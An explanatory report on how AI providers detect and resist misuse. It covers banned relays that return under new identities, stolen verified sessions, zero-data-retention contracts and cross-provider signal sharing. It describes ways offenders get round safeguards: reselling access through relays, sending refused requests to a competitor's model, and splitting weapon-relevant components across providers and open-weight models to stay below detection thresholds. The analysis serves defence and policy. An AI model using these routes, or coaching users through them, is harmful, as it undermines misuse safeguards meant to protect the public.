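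Banned users can also return with an empty record. The first biology case involved a research platform that served dozens of life scientists from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relays. The operator returned within days and was developing the platform again within weeks, using consumer subscriptions under new identities.

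Providers can look for the relay instead of the individual user. Anthropic uses account data and irregular activity to connect accounts to the organisation behind them, and it can require users to verify their identity when it suspects resale. An unusual mix of subjects on a shared account could also be a clue, although a busy office might produce the same mix.

Stricter identity checks make verified accounts more valuable to steal. Anthropic reports that some groups try to reach restricted models through trusted access programmes and companies that evaluate models. One criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. All of them failed, but the same person had captured verified sessions on other online services after victims completed genuine identity checks. Even when a provider knows that a real person passed the check, it may not know who is using the account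 a month later.

### Privacy and contracts that keep no data

A record of what someone has obtained from a chatbot may include medical questions, legal problems and unpublished work. The longer a provider keeps it, the more it reveals, and the more damage a leak or an intrusive investigation could do.

Users may not know which company has their data. Anthropic found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude. In its investigation, Anthropic found one firm's internal plans and working login details for a Russian government database. The customers probably didn't know that an American company had received their data.

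Anthropic considers some of what it learns useful for public safety, because researchers reveal things about biological threats that governments don't know. A scientist with a confidential project could take this to mean that a private company is reading their work and deciding whether to tell the authorities.

Some businesses have contracts for *zero data retention*, under which the provider doesn't keep their conversations. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but the provider has no history to compare it with. The banned biology platform used such a service to hide its users' requests, and its users continued to reach Claude through companies with similar arrangements.

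When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began requiring these customers to let it keep data for 30 days. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that serious misuse can be spread across many sessions and accounts. Many customers, especially in regulated industries, said the requirement made the model difficult to use. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) describes the company as backing away from the requirement after this pushback.

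Under Anthropic's replacement system, customers can keep the logs in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's software analyses recent traffic and sends any warnings to the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier. Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without retention until the new system was ready.

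This arrangement suits a bank whose key has been stolen, because the bank wants to know about the theft, but it would work badly if the customer were the offender. Warnings about the biology platform's users, for example, would have gone to the operator who was helping them avoid the safeguards. A provider therefore still has to choose carefully who gets such a contract. Separate logs also make it harder to recognise an attacker who spreads work over several customers' stolen keys.

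Consumers have less choice. Anthropic already keeps conversations on its free and individual paid plans, so the compromise mainly protects organisations large enough to negotiate.

Deleting conversations after 30 days protects privacy better than keeping them permanently, though a patient offender can wait longer than that. A provider could reveal less about each user by deleting the conversations and keeping only a list of components, as Magnet's design would allow. But reviewers couldn't then check a flag against the original conversation, and the list alone could do a lot of damage if it wrongly linked someone to a weapons project.

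### Sharing signals between providers

Sharing information could help when an offender uses several companies' models. The biology platform sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, so Anthropic could see the attempt to get around its safeguards, but the competitor had the answers. Anthropic shared its findings with the affected AI companies, as it did in the dating-app case.

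The main danger is that one company's mistake could get an honest user banned everywhere. Suppose five companies each wrongly flag 1% of honest users, independently. If a flag from any company led all five to ban the user, 4.9% of honest users would lose access to every model. Requiring flags from two companies would cut this to 0.1%, but an offender who used only one company would escape. The errors wouldn't be independent in practice, because a security tester's work looks suspicious to every company. Companies can reduce the harm by treating another company's flag as a reason to investigate rather than to ban.

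Companies have so far mostly shared the results of completed investigations, such as the internet addresses an offender used. This exposes few honest people, but it works only after somebody has recognised the offender. A ring that splits four components evenly between two companies escapes both. To find it, the companies would have to pool records of customers whom neither suspects, nearly all of them honest. Even then, the ring could stay below a threshold of three components by getting two of the four from an open-weight model on its own computer.
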